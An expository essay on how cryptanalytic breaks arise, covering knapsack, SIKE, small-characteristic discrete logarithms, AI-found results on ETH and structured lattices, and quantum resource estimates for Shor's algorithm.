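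| Supersingular curves | Weil pairing | 1940 | 1991 | 51 |
| | Elliptic-curve cryptography | 1985 | 1991 | 6 |
| | Miller's fast algorithm for the pairing | 1986 | 1991 | 5 |
| SIKE | Kani's theorem | 1997 | 2022 | 25 |
| | Formulas for gluing two curves together | 2000 | 2022 | 22 |
| | The key exchange itself (SIDH) | 2011 | 2022 | 11 |
| | Petit's attack using torsion points | 2017 | 2022 | 5 |

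An attack can't happen until its last ingredient exists, so the shortest gap for each target is a better measure of how long the attack was available than the longer ones. That gap is one year for Merkle–Hellman and five for supersingular curves. For SIKE it is eleven years, or five if Castryck and Decru needed Petit's idea of combining the secret isogeny with one the attacker controls.

The Weil pairing was no use to an attacker in 1940, because the known formula was a ratio of two polynomials whose degrees grew exponentially with the length of the input, and nobody could evaluate it at cryptographic sizes. In *Short Programs for Functions on Curves*, Miller (2024) describes trying to connect the two kinds of discrete logarithm in response to a challenge from the computer scientist Manuel Blum. A talk by Erich Kaltofen suggested a way to compute the pairing in a short sequence of steps.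 STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, rejected the resulting paper in 1986. Miller thought very few people would be interested, so he handed out copies instead of publishing it. One copy went to Vanstone, who used the algorithm in the 1991 attack. The algorithm was the last thing the attack needed, but it was available only to people who had heard of it, and they still took five years to produce the kind of attack Miller had in mind.

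The knapsack break also depended on a chance meeting. Smeets recounts in *The History of the LLL-algorithm* that in 1980 two computer scientists asked Hendrik Lenstra how to tell whether a very long, thin triangle contains a grid point. Lenstra answered that Gauss's method would work. When they came back in October, he nearly sent them away, but asked why the triangle mattered. They explained that it was a special case of integer programming, and within about 45 minutes Lenstra had extended the method to any number of dimensions. Lenstra doubts he would have thought of the algorithm without the question. The first version of his paper appeared in April 1981, and Shamir broke Merkle–Hellman a year later. Hellman, whose own group had tried something similar, told Kolata that Shamir knew more about integer programming.

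### Why attacks could pile up

These histories suggest a general argument. Suppose 10,000 published theorems might bear on 100 cryptosystems, giving a million pairs to try. If both numbers double, there are four million pairs, and the number of ways to combine two theorems with one cryptosystem grows about eightfold. The number of people who know both the theorem and the cryptosystem in a given pair is unlikely to grow as fast. Untried combinations therefore accumulate, and some may yield attacks.

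SIKE fits the argument well. Galbraith wrote *Kani for Beginners* to show how close Kani's theorem is to SIDH. Alice and Bob reach their shared secret through a square of four curves, the same diagram that Kani called an "isogeny diamond configuration". Yet even Galbraith, who had helped to find an earlier weakness in SIDH, called the attack "quite a shock" in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022).

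The same thing happens outside cryptography. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how often points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The counterexample used algebraic number theory. Schneier (2026) argues in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that a specialist in that field who looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but that these specialists had no reason to look.

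A break can come without warning if it only requires connecting two fields, because a theorem doesn't reduce the computation needed for the best known attack until someone connects it to the cryptosystem.

### Attacks that needed a new step

Some sudden breaks do not fit this account. In addition to the weaknesses that cryptanalysts found in MD5 during the 1990s, the 2004 attack needed a differential path through all 64 steps, which Xiaoyun Wang's team built by hand. The path was new and specific to MD5, so nobody could have assembled it from published theorems.

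The 2026 attack on seven-round AES also had a new central step. Earlier attacks of the same type had to try 256 values at one stage and look each one up in a large table. Anthropic reports that its model devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so the attack doesn't have to try each one. Computing the fingerprint takes extra work, but after further optimisations the attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. This speedup reduced the security of seven-round AES by eight to ten bits, far less than SIKE or MD5 lost.

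New and old steps are often hard to separate. Lenstra's algorithm was new in 1981, although it extended a method of Gauss's. The SIKE attack used Kani's theorem in a new way, to test guesses about a secret path. Of the breaks described so far, SIKE's is the best example of a latent insight overhang. The knapsack break came too soon after the last result it needed for much of an overhang to form.

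### Combinations that led nowhere

Anyone can make an attack look old by tracing its mathematics back far enough. Robert's version of the SIKE attack relies on a theorem that Lagrange proved in 1770, which would put 252 years between the theorem and the attack. To show that old theorems endanger cryptography, one would also have to count the theorems that people tried to use without success. Most such failures go unpublished, but a few are recorded.

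Index calculus, a method from the 1920s for finding discrete logarithms, writes random powers as products of small primes and then solves the resulting equations. In 1989 Koblitz proposed cryptography based on hyperelliptic curves, which have equations of higher degree than elliptic curves. Five years later Leonard Adleman, Jonathan DeMarrais and Ming-Deh Huang adapted index calculus to break schemes using curves of very high degree, which surprised people who were thinking of using them. The method does not work on ordinary elliptic curves, because they have too few points that could take the place of small primes.

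In 1998 the number theorist Joseph Silverman proposed an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography called xedni calculus ("index" backwards). It moved a few points from the finite number system to a curve over the ordinary fractions, where a relation between them, if one existed, would reveal x. The attack used ideas from the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a major open question about elliptic curves. At first nobody could tell whether it would work, and Koblitz and colleagues remember fearing that supporters of RSA would announce the end of elliptic-curve cryptography. The attack turned out to take more than exponential time, for essentially the reason Miller had given in 1985 for the failure of index calculus.

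A more recent failure concerned HAWK, the lattice signature scheme that Anthropic's model weakened. In June 2026 Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, combined a 2025 result with an older algorithm and concluded, under four unproven assumptions, that they could recover a key in polynomial time. Within a week they acknowledged a counting error and withdrew that conclusion. Four weeks later Anthropic published a working attack on the same scheme. An observer who knew only which techniques each attack combined could not have told which of the two to believe.

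### HAWK and the effect of thorough search

The HAWK attack depends on a hidden symmetry of the lattice. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, credited by The Hacker News (2026), had shown that finding such a symmetry would permit an attack, but not whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattice. Anthropic's model found one after an extensive review of the literature.

Matthew Green wrote on Cryptography Engineering in July 2026 that the attack on HAWK uses no fundamentally new mathematics and "simply extends a bunch of tools that were lying around". Green thought someone had merely applied the known tools much more thoroughly, the kind of work that suits AI, but added that specialists might disagree. The symmetry itself was a new discovery, which two years of expert review of HAWK had missed. The case therefore supports the idea that attacks can lie within reach of known methods for years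 before anyone finds them.

If machines can search the literature thoroughly, they could produce a burst of breaks followed by depletion, or a continuing supply. A simple model with invented numbers relates the two. Suppose that new theorems and new schemes make one more attack possible each year, and that people find undiscovered attacks at a rate of 5% a year. The number of undiscovered attacks settles at 20, and people find one a year, on average twenty years after it became possible. If machines then search twenty times as fast, they find about 13 attacks in the first year, five in the second and three in the third, after which the rate falls back towards one a year. Faster search permanently shortens the average delay from twenty years to one, but the long-run rate of breaks depends only on how fast new attacks become possible.

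Nobody knows how many weaknesses remain undiscovered. Anthropic expects little-studied ciphers to have some "lying dormant", and there is some evidence for this. The abstract quoted in Schneier's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a test of five AI models on 191 tasks, drawn mainly from past US standards competitions. The models found new weaknesses, including a way to recover keys from an encryption scheme called SpoC. However, Anthropic has reported gains of less than a factor of ten on SHA-1 and the cipher Salsa20, which are both heavily studied. This suggests that few weaknesses remain where many people have already looked, at least in symmetric designs. Green expects AI to make more progress against public-key cryptography.

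New targets also keep appearing. In *AI grinding*, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik describes using AI to examine a scheme for computing on encrypted data in August 2026, the month a journal published it, and finding a flaw the same day. Under some settings the paper allowed, the random noise meant to protect the key vanished. Olejnik reports that most AI-generated ideas fail, but he expects many more flaws to be found in papers from earlier years.

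A break can also lead to new systems for cryptanalysts to attack. Cryptographers avoided supersingular curves for almost a decade after 1991, then returned to them because the pairing made new kinds of encryption possible. One of these is identity-based encryption, in which a person's name or email address can serve as the public key. Menezes (2007) surveys this history in *Supersingular Elliptic Curves in Cryptography*.

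The supply would grow faster if AI also produced new mathematics. In the August 2026 essay on mathematics, Schneier thought AI was good at recombining known ideas but had not yet built a substantial new theory, and he guessed that it would become creative enough to do so sooner rather than later. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* argues that AI has a real chance of proving every relevant algorithm breakable. AI could do that by searching the existing literature only if the necessary theorems were already there, and the failed attacks on ordinary elliptic curves provide no evidence that they are.

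Several people may now reach the same result almost at once. Scientific American describes two teams that reached the same cryptographic result with help from the same AI model, about two weeks after the idea first came up. One of the researchers then realised that the model's first construction was essentially one that other cryptographers had published earlier that year. A designer who learns of an attack with help from an AI model has to assume that an attacker with the same model can find it too.

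## Attacks that change the growth rate

Shamir's attack on Merkle–Hellman and Robert's attack on SIKE made existing keys easy to break. They also made the work of breaking a key grow so slowly with key length that longer keys didn't help. These two effects can occur separately. Attacks on discrete logarithms in one kind of finite field reached a slower growth rate months before one widely studied curve lost most of its security. In late 2026, AI models improved the growth rates for two other famous problems, but neither result makes problems of practical size easier to solve.

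### Discrete logarithms in small characteristic

The elements of a prime field are the remainders modulo a prime p. Other fields have pⁿ elements, which are polynomials of degree below n with coefficients modulo p. To multiply two elements, one multiplies the polynomials and takes the remainder on division by a fixed polynomial of degree n. The prime p is the field's characteristic. If p is 2, each element is a string of n bits, which suits computer hardware.

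For example, if p = 2, n = 3 and the fixed polynomial is X³ + X + 1, the first seven powers of X are X, X², X + 1, X² + X, X² + X + 1, X² + 1 and 1. The discrete logarithm of X² + 1 is 6 because it is the sixth power.

Index calculus here uses low-degree polynomials in place of small primes. In the example, X² + 1 equals (X + 1)², so its logarithm is twice that of X + 1, which is 3. In a large field, the attacker collects enough such equations to find the logarithms of all the low-degree polynomials, then expresses the target in terms of those polynomials. The older methods got each equation from a high-degree polynomial that happened to split into low-degree factors. Such polynomials are rare, and finding them took most of the work. In 1984 Don Coppersmith found an algorithm for characteristic 2 with α = 1/3 in L-notation, and α stayed at 1/3 for almost thirty years.

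In February 2013 Antoine Joux found a way to get the equations almost for free. It starts from a polynomial that always splits completely. If q is the size of a finite field, then:

X^q − X = the product of (X − r) over all q elements r of the field

With q = 3, for instance, X³ − X = X(X − 1)(X − 2). Replacing X by (aX + b)/(cX + d) and clearing the denominators gives:

(aX + b)^q · (cX + d) − (aX + b) · (cX + d)^q = a product of linear factors

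On the left side, the middle terms of (aX + b)^q vanish because q is a power of the characteristic, leaving a^q·X^q + b^q. Joux chose the field's fixed polynomial so that X^q equals a ratio of two polynomials of degree at most 2. Substituting this ratio reduces the left side to degree at most 3. About one cubic in six splits into linear factors, so trying different values of a, b, c and d quickly produces all the equations the attacker needs.

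The harder part was now the descent, in which the attacker breaks the target, a high-degree polynomial, into pieces of lower and lower degree. The descent brought the whole algorithm to α = 1/4. If the constant c in the formula were 1 for both α = 1/3 and α = 1/4, the work for a 6,000-bit field would fall from about 2⁹⁵ steps to about 2⁵⁷.

In June 2013 Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry, Joux and Emmanuel Thomé used the same identity for the descent. They substituted the target polynomial P, of degree D, for X. The left side then has degree about 3D, and for a reasonable share of the choices of a, b, c and d it splits into factors of degree at most D/2. About q² of these equations are enough to isolate P. This replaces one problem of degree D with roughly q²D problems of half the degree, and after log₂ D rounds only linear polynomials remain. The total number of problems is at most about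 (q²D)^(log₂ D), which is quasi-polynomial because q and D are no larger than about the number of bits in a field element. The analysis relied on unproven assumptions, but in 2019 Thorsten Kleinjung and Benjamin Wesolowski proved that quasi-polynomial time is possible in any fixed characteristic.

This descent is slow at moderate sizes. With q = D = 256, the field has 4,096 bits, and eight rounds produce about 2¹⁶⁴ problems. The formula for the older α = 1/3 method (with c = 1.53) gives only about 2¹²⁴ steps. An attacker could still combine the new way of collecting equations with other kinds of descent, and the record computations of the time used such combinations.

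### Records and the "128-bit" curve

The table lists record computations in characteristic 2.

| Date | Size of the field in bits |
|---|---|
| September 2005 | 613 |
| February 2013 | 1,778, then 1,971 |
| March 2013 | 4,080 |
| April 2013 | 6,120 |
| May 2013 | 6,168 |
| January 2014 | 9,234 |
| July 2019 | 30,750 |

The record grew tenfold in the months before the quasi-polynomial algorithm appeared. Joux's computation in May 2013 took less than 550 core-hours, or about three weeks on a single core. The quasi-polynomial descent first played a central part in a record in 2019, when a team including Kleinjung and Wesolowski spent about 2,900 core-years on the 30,750-bit field. Boudot and colleagues set the prime-field record that same year, spending about 3,100 core-years on 795 bits.

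These fields are favourable cases because the identity works best when the field's degree is a small multiple of q + 1 or q − 1. The degree 6,168 is 24 × (2⁸ + 1), and 30,750 is 30 × (2¹⁰ + 1). Designers of real systems had no reason to choose such degrees.

A supersingular curve over the field with 2¹²²³ elements was a popular choice for pairing-based cryptography. The pairing moves its discrete logarithms into a field of 4 × 1,223 = 4,892 bits, where the older formula gives about 2¹³⁴ steps, and designers rated the curve at 128 bits of security. After the breakthroughs of 2013, Gora Adj, Alfred Menezes and two colleagues worked out how much computation the new algorithms would need to attack particular curves. They concluded that this curve was unaffected, but that a related curve of higher degree, over the field with 2³⁶⁷ elements, had dropped from 128 bits of security to 94.6.

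In February 2014 Robert Granger, Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel found a better way to represent the field and ways to carry out the descent with less computation. They estimated the first curve's security at about 59 bits and broke the second curve completely. The 69-bit drop in the first curve's security equals 138 years of hardware progress if computing power doubles every two years. The best growth rate was quasi-polynomial both before and after this advance, so a graph of growth rates would not show it.

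Joux's attack does not work on prime fields. His identity needs a power q, much smaller than the field, for which the middle terms of (aX + b)^q vanish. In a prime field the characteristic is as large as the field, so no such q exists. The number field sieve is still the best method for prime fields. Most deployed versions of Diffie–Hellman used prime fields or ordinary elliptic curves, so few users had to change anything.

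### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The second result concerns 3-SAT, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Given a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", each with at most three variables, the task is to find true or false values that satisfy every clause. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ assignments to try. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm that takes about φⁿ steps, where φ is the golden ratio, 1.618. This equals 2^(0.694n), which is faster than trying every assignment but still exponential.

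The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that better algorithms for 3-SAT can reduce the exponent in the running time only up to a point. Formally, there is some δ above zero such that no algorithm solves every instance with n variables in 2^(δn) steps. The hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP, and complexity theorists used it to argue that many other algorithms could not be improved much.

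In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that the hypothesis is false. According to a simplified version of OpenAI's proof by Shiva Kintali, which Cook quotes, for every ε above zero an algorithm can solve 3-SAT with n variables and m clauses in at most

C_ε · (n + m + 1)^(c_ε) · 2^(εn)

bit operations. C_ε and c_ε are constants that depend on ε but not on the input. With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 variables, the last factor is 2¹⁰⁰. However, the theorem sets no limit on how large the two constants become as ε shrinks. P versus NP remains open, since the new algorithm still takes more than polynomial time.

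This is a large jump when measured by growth rate. Uwe Schöning brought the exponent down to 0.415n in 1999, and by 2019 the best algorithm had reached about 0.386n. At the average rate since 1985, the exponent would have taken about 43 more years to reach zero. It took seven, so AI Impacts' method gives a discontinuity of 36 years. If the trend starts in 1999 instead, progress before 2026 looks much slower and the discontinuity is about 260 years.

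The result does not reduce the number of steps needed to solve any real input. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every assignment. The algorithm in the main text needs an input with 2^(10¹⁰) variables. A better version in an appendix is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer could store an input large enough to benefit, and the 1985 algorithm is faster on every formula that a computer can store.

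The result still matters to theorists because theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem has no fast algorithm" no longer support any conclusion about the problem. The same is true of theorems that assumed a stronger version of the hypothesis. Szeider also checked the formal statement that OpenAI had verified in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound that is still subexponential.

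Cryptographers soon asked whether the algorithm could attack lattices. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, translates one version of the lattice problem into a network of true-or-false constraints with about N connections. The attack then takes 2^(O(N/√log N)) steps. The divisor √log N grows so slowly that it reaches ten only when N reaches 2¹⁰⁰ (with logarithms to base 2). The paper rules out an advantage at any concrete size because the underlying algorithm needs enormous inputs.

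### Learning with errors in practice

ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which NIST made standards in 2024, rely on learning with errors. A small example shows how the errors hide a message. Let the modulus be 17 and the receiver's secret list (3, 5). The receiver publishes several equations that are slightly wrong:

4s₁ + 7s₂ ≈ 14

9s₁ + 2s₂ ≈ 2

6s₁ + 11s₂ ≈ 5

The exact right-hand sides are 13, 3 and 5, so the errors are 1, −1 and 0. To send one bit, the sender adds up a random selection of the equations, then adds 8 (about half of 17) to the right side if the bit is 1. Adding the first and third equations gives 10s₁ + s₂ ≈ 2 modulo 17, so to send a 1 the sender transmits the coefficients 10 and 1 and the number 10. The receiver computes 10 × 3 + 5 = 35, which is 1 modulo 17, and subtracts that 1 from the transmitted 10 to get 9. This is close to half of 17, so the bit is 1. If the bit were 0, the result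 would have been 1, which is close to zero.

An eavesdropper can try every secret when there are two unknowns. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of the standard, has 512 unknowns and a modulus of 3,329. A system of 512 equations in 512 unknowns would need 262,144 coefficients without structure. ML-KEM reduces this to 1,024 by replacing numbers with polynomials.

Each polynomial has n coefficients, where n is a power of two, and the rule Xⁿ = −1 keeps products to the same length. Multiplying by X shifts each coefficient one place to the right and moves the last to the front with its sign reversed. For n = 4, the coefficients (1, 2, 3, 4) become (−4, 1, 2, 3). Repeating this multiplication turns one polynomial into n rows of coefficients, each shifted in the same way from the row before.

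The secret consists of k such polynomials, and the corresponding lattice is a module lattice of rank k and degree n. All versions of ML-KEM use n = 256, with k = 2, 3 or 4, and a larger k gives a higher security level. The shifted rows are the extra symmetry that makes this a structured lattice.

### The quasi-polynomial algorithm for module lattices

On 30 November 2026, after two weeks of rumours, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. An internal research version of its AI model Claude had found the results. News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) identifies the main paper as "Galactic quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for integral and module lattices". The paper proves that a quantum computer can exploit the symmetry.

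The year before, *A Quasi-polynomial Time Algorithm for the Extrapolated Dihedral Coset Problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025) had come close with a milder result, an algorithm for a quantum problem to which learning with errors can be converted. The algorithm needs quasi-polynomially many samples, but the conversion from standard learning with errors supplies only polynomially many, so the result did not affect standard settings.

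CIRG, the group of cryptographers to whom Anthropic had shown its results two weeks before publication, gives the running time of the new algorithm as

n^(poly(k) · log n)

ignoring factors that are polynomial in the length of the input. Here poly(k) stands for some polynomial in the rank. For any fixed rank, the time is n^(O(log n)), which is quasi-polynomial.

If the time were exactly n^(log₂ n), an attack at degree n = 256 would take 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps, not many more than the SHA-1 collision of 2017 took. Doubling the degree to 512 would raise this only to 2⁸¹. But the constant hidden by the O and the polynomial in k are both in the exponent, so a constant of 10 would multiply the exponent by 10, turning 2⁶⁴ steps into 2⁶⁴⁰.

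The next table shows the effect of the rank at n = 256. The polynomials are invented for illustration, and the logarithm is base 2.

| Running time | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^(log n) | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁶⁴ |
| n^(k log n) | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁹² | 2²⁵⁶ |
| n^(k² log n) | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁵⁷⁶ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| n^(k³ log n) | 2⁵¹² | 2¹⁷²⁸ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |

CIRG used AI models to optimise the real algorithm before estimating how many operations it would need. The estimate is far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations for both ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest signature version, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. The older attacks need much less computation, though still far too much to be feasible. The standards have therefore lost no bits of security so far.

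The speedup applies as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and raise k, which greatly increases the computation the new attack requires. FN-DSA, a third lattice standard, is more exposed because it reaches its higher security level by doubling n from 512 to 1,024. Ryan includes it among the schemes whose key strengths cryptographers should reassess, but stresses that all these values of n are far smaller than the attack needs.

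Anthropic found no faster attack on mainstream schemes that use unstructured lattices, and its other three papers include results that support the security of these lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence in their favour. Anthropic also found no better attack for ordinary computers on mainstream structured schemes. A failed search by a capable AI model is a new kind of evidence, and it is hard to weigh without knowing how thorough the search was. CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they try, which systems they fail to break, and how much effort they spend on each.

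Growth rates for unstructured lattices can also change. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, September 2026) gives an algorithm for ordinary computers that solves some unstructured versions of learning with errors in 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)) steps. This is technically subexponential, but ln ln n grows so slowly that it is below 2 when n is 1,024 and reaches 10 only when n has more than 9,500 digits. Hu's analysis does not directly cover ML-KEM.

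### Whether the constants will fall

Steven Galbraith explained the word "galactic" to the Science Media Centre by describing a recipe that needs more eggs than all the world's chickens can lay, News Wire reports. In *Now It Can Be Told*, written hours before the papers came out, the quantum computing theorist Aaronson (2026) accepted that the huge constants made the attack impractical but added that "constants can be and very often are improved". Years earlier, he had asked why NIST did not accept larger keys in return for lattices with less structure, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

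After reading the papers, Aaronson added that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the danger to real encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve that part (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*). CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but considers it an open question whether the improvements will reduce the resources needed to break the standards.

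The "128-bit" curve is a good precedent for Aaronson's warning. According to a careful estimate, the new algorithms had no effect on its security, but within months better engineering had removed 69 bits of it. Matrix multiplication is a precedent against the warning. Theorists have repeatedly lowered the exponent for large matrices since the 1980s, yet practical software still uses the schoolbook method or Volker Strassen's algorithm of 1969. *What AI math is like* (2026) lists a new exponent of 9/4 among several recent AI discoveries, and describes most of them, but not all, as galactic.

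The gap for lattices is much wider than it was for the curve, where the exponent only had to fall by about half. NIST's target for ML-KEM-512 is to be at least as hard to break as 128-bit AES. An attack of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would need an exponent about eight times smaller to reach 2¹²⁸, and the actual attack takes far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Joux's method had also broken records within weeks of its discovery, an early sign that it worked at practical sizes. There has been no such sign for the lattice algorithm. According to News Wire, Anthropic tried and failed to extend it into a practical threat to widely used systems, though the company says the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

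An improvement in the exponent could nevertheless come in one step, as it did for the curve. An attacker would still need a large quantum computer, on which Shor's algorithm would break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources. CIRG therefore advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards. It recommends using the highest security level each application can support, which for ML-KEM means a higher rank, and combining schemes based on different mathematics. Such combinations are already common. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large network provider, usually alongside an older algorithm that an attacker would also have to break.

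## Shor's algorithm and the wait for hardware

In 1994 Peter Shor of AT&T found a quantum algorithm that factors numbers and finds discrete logarithms in polynomial time. It needs only a large enough quantum computer to break RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography, but thirty-two years later no machine can run it on keys of the size people use. The lattice algorithm of November 2026 would need far better constants as well as a quantum computer.

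### Factoring by finding a period

For N = 15, we can pick a number that has no common factor with it, such as 7. The powers of 7 leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1 when divided by 15, and then the sequence repeats, so its period is 4. This means that 7⁴ − 1, which equals (7² − 1)(7² + 1), is a multiple of 15. Since 7² leaves a remainder of 4, the two brackets leave remainders of 3 and 5. Neither bracket is a multiple of 15, but their product is, so each must share a factor with 15. The greatest common divisor of 3 and 15 is 3, and that of 5 and 15 is 5.

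If the powers of a have period r modulo N, the attacker computes the greatest common divisor of N with a^(r/2) − 1 and with a^(r/2) + 1. This fails if r is odd or if a^(r/2) leaves the same remainder as −1 when divided by N. For example, the powers of 14 have period 2 modulo 15, but 14 is equivalent to −1, so the method returns only 1 and 15. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* shows that a randomly chosen a works at least half the time when N is a product of two odd primes.

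The link between factoring and periods dates from 1976. It doesn't help an ordinary computer, because the period of a 2,048-bit number is usually almost as large as the number, and listing the powers would take far longer than factoring by other methods.

### What the quantum Fourier transform does

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Eight qubits can hold a superposition of all 256 eight-bit values. Each value has an amplitude, a complex number whose squared magnitude is the probability of measuring that value. A quantum computer can use this superposition to compute 7ˣ modulo 15 for all 256 values of x at once, but measuring the qubits immediately afterward would give only one random x with its result and destroy the rest.

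Suppose the power turns out to be 7. The register then holds the 64 values of x that produce it, which are 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 253. Their spacing is the period, but measuring the register would return only one of them, and the starting point changes from run to run.

The quantum Fourier transform makes the spacing measurable. It gives each number c from 0 to 255 a new amplitude, proportional to the sum of exp(2πi·xc/256) over the 64 values of x. Each term is an arrow of length 1. If c is 64, adding 4 to x turns the arrow through a full circle, so all 64 arrows point the same way and the sum is large. If c is 32, each step is half a circle and the arrows cancel in pairs. The arrows cancel for every c except 0, 64, 128 and 192, which each have a probability of one quarter. A different starting point rotates all the arrows by the same angle, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

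Dividing the result by 256 gives a multiple of 1/4. The results 64 and 192 give 1/4 and 3/4, and the denominator of each is the period, 4. The attacker has to run the computation again if the result is 128, which gives 1/2 and so the wrong period of 2, or 0, which gives no information about the period. With larger numbers the peaks are slightly blurred, because the period rarely divides the size of the register. Continued fractions then recover the right fraction, provided the register has about twice as many bits as N.

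The transform takes relatively few basic operations, 28 for eight qubits and about 8.4 million for 4,096. Nearly all the work goes into computing the powers.

### Discrete logarithms and elliptic curves

To find x from g and h = gˣ modulo a prime, the quantum computer evaluates gᵃ · h⁻ᵇ for many pairs (a, b) at once. This equals g^(a − xb), so increasing a by x and b by 1 leaves the value unchanged. The values now repeat in two dimensions, and the direction in which they repeat gives x. For example, if the prime is 7, g is 3 and h is 6, the pairs (0, 0), (3, 1) and (6, 2) all give 1, so x is 3.

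On an elliptic curve, the computer evaluates aG − bQ, where G is a public point and Q is the user's public key. Shor's method works even on the ordinary curves that resist index calculus, because it needs only a commutative operation that a computer can perform quickly. In theory, the method therefore broke all three main public-key systems in use in 1994.

### The size of the jump

The best classical algorithm for factoring was subexponential and Shor's is polynomial. For elliptic curves, the change was from exponential to polynomial.

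For a 2,048-bit RSA key, the number field sieve formula gives about 2¹¹⁷ steps. A recent version of Shor's algorithm needs about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, or 2³³. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, and these gates take up most of the computation. The difference is a factor of 2⁸⁴, or 84 bits, but quantum gates are slow. The machine in that design would run about 15,000 Toffoli gates a second, while an ordinary processor core performs about a billion steps a second. Compared with the running time on a single core, the gain is 68 bits, equal to 136 years of hardware progress if computing power doubles every two years.

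Shor's algorithm brought no practical gain in 1994. Shor wrote that "nobody knows how to build a quantum computer" and warned that scaling one up might present fundamental difficulties. The mathematics is not in doubt, and *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives computer-checked versions of the attacks on 2,048-bit RSA and on P-256, a common elliptic curve.

### Estimates of the machine

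Operations on physical qubits typically fail about once in a thousand times, and the attack needs billions of operations in a row. Error correction encodes one reliable logical qubit in many physical ones and repeatedly checks them for errors without reading the data. Researchers therefore estimate how many physical qubits an attacker would need, and for how long.

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking 2048-bit RSA would take 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) reduced that estimate to 897,864. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gave an estimate for secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) covered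 both RSA and secp256k1. The company IonQ's estimate comes from *Quantum Computing in November 2026* (Heffernan, 2026), a news round-up that also promotes post-quantum software.

| Date | Target | Assumed hardware | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2,048-bit RSA | Flat grid, 0.1% error rate | 1 billion | 1.1 days |
| 2019 | 2,048-bit RSA | Flat grid, 0.1% error rate | 20 million | 8 hours |
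| 2025 | 2,048-bit RSA | Flat grid, 0.1% error rate | under 1 million | 5 days |
| October 2026 | 2,048-bit RSA | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.1 days |
| March 2026 | 256-bit curve | Flat grid, 0.1% error rate | under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes |
| September 2026 | 256-bit curve | Trapped ions | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt |
| October 2026 | 256-bit curve | Cat qubits | 29,588 | 1 hour |

Shor's algorithm needs far fewer gates to break the curve than to break RSA because the curve's numbers are an eighth as long. The short keys that are an advantage of elliptic curves against classical attacks therefore make them more vulnerable to quantum ones.

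### Where the gains came from

Between 2012 and 2019, better circuits cut the number of Toffoli gates needed to break RSA from 340 billion to 2.7 billion. Each gate uses up specially prepared quantum states. Dedicated areas of the chip, called factories, produce these states, and the number of factories needed fell from 1,200 to 28.

The 2025 estimate combined a better algorithm with better error correction. Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher had found a way to compute the powers approximately, in small pieces, so the machine never has to store a full 2,048-bit result. Their version needed 2 trillion Toffoli gates. Gidney reduced that to 6.5 billion and used about 1,400 logical qubits, compared with about 6,200 in 2019. He also stored idle logical qubits more densely, using 430 physical qubits for each instead of 1,352. Without the denser storage, his design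 would need about 2.1 million physical qubits, slightly more than twice as many.

The assumptions about hardware stayed the same from 2019 to 2025, but the computation went from eight hours to five days. Multiplying qubits by days gives 5.9 million for the earlier design and about 4.5 million for the later one, a saving of only a quarter. Gidney had mostly made the machine smaller by letting it run longer. That still helps an attacker, because the obstacle is the size of the machine.

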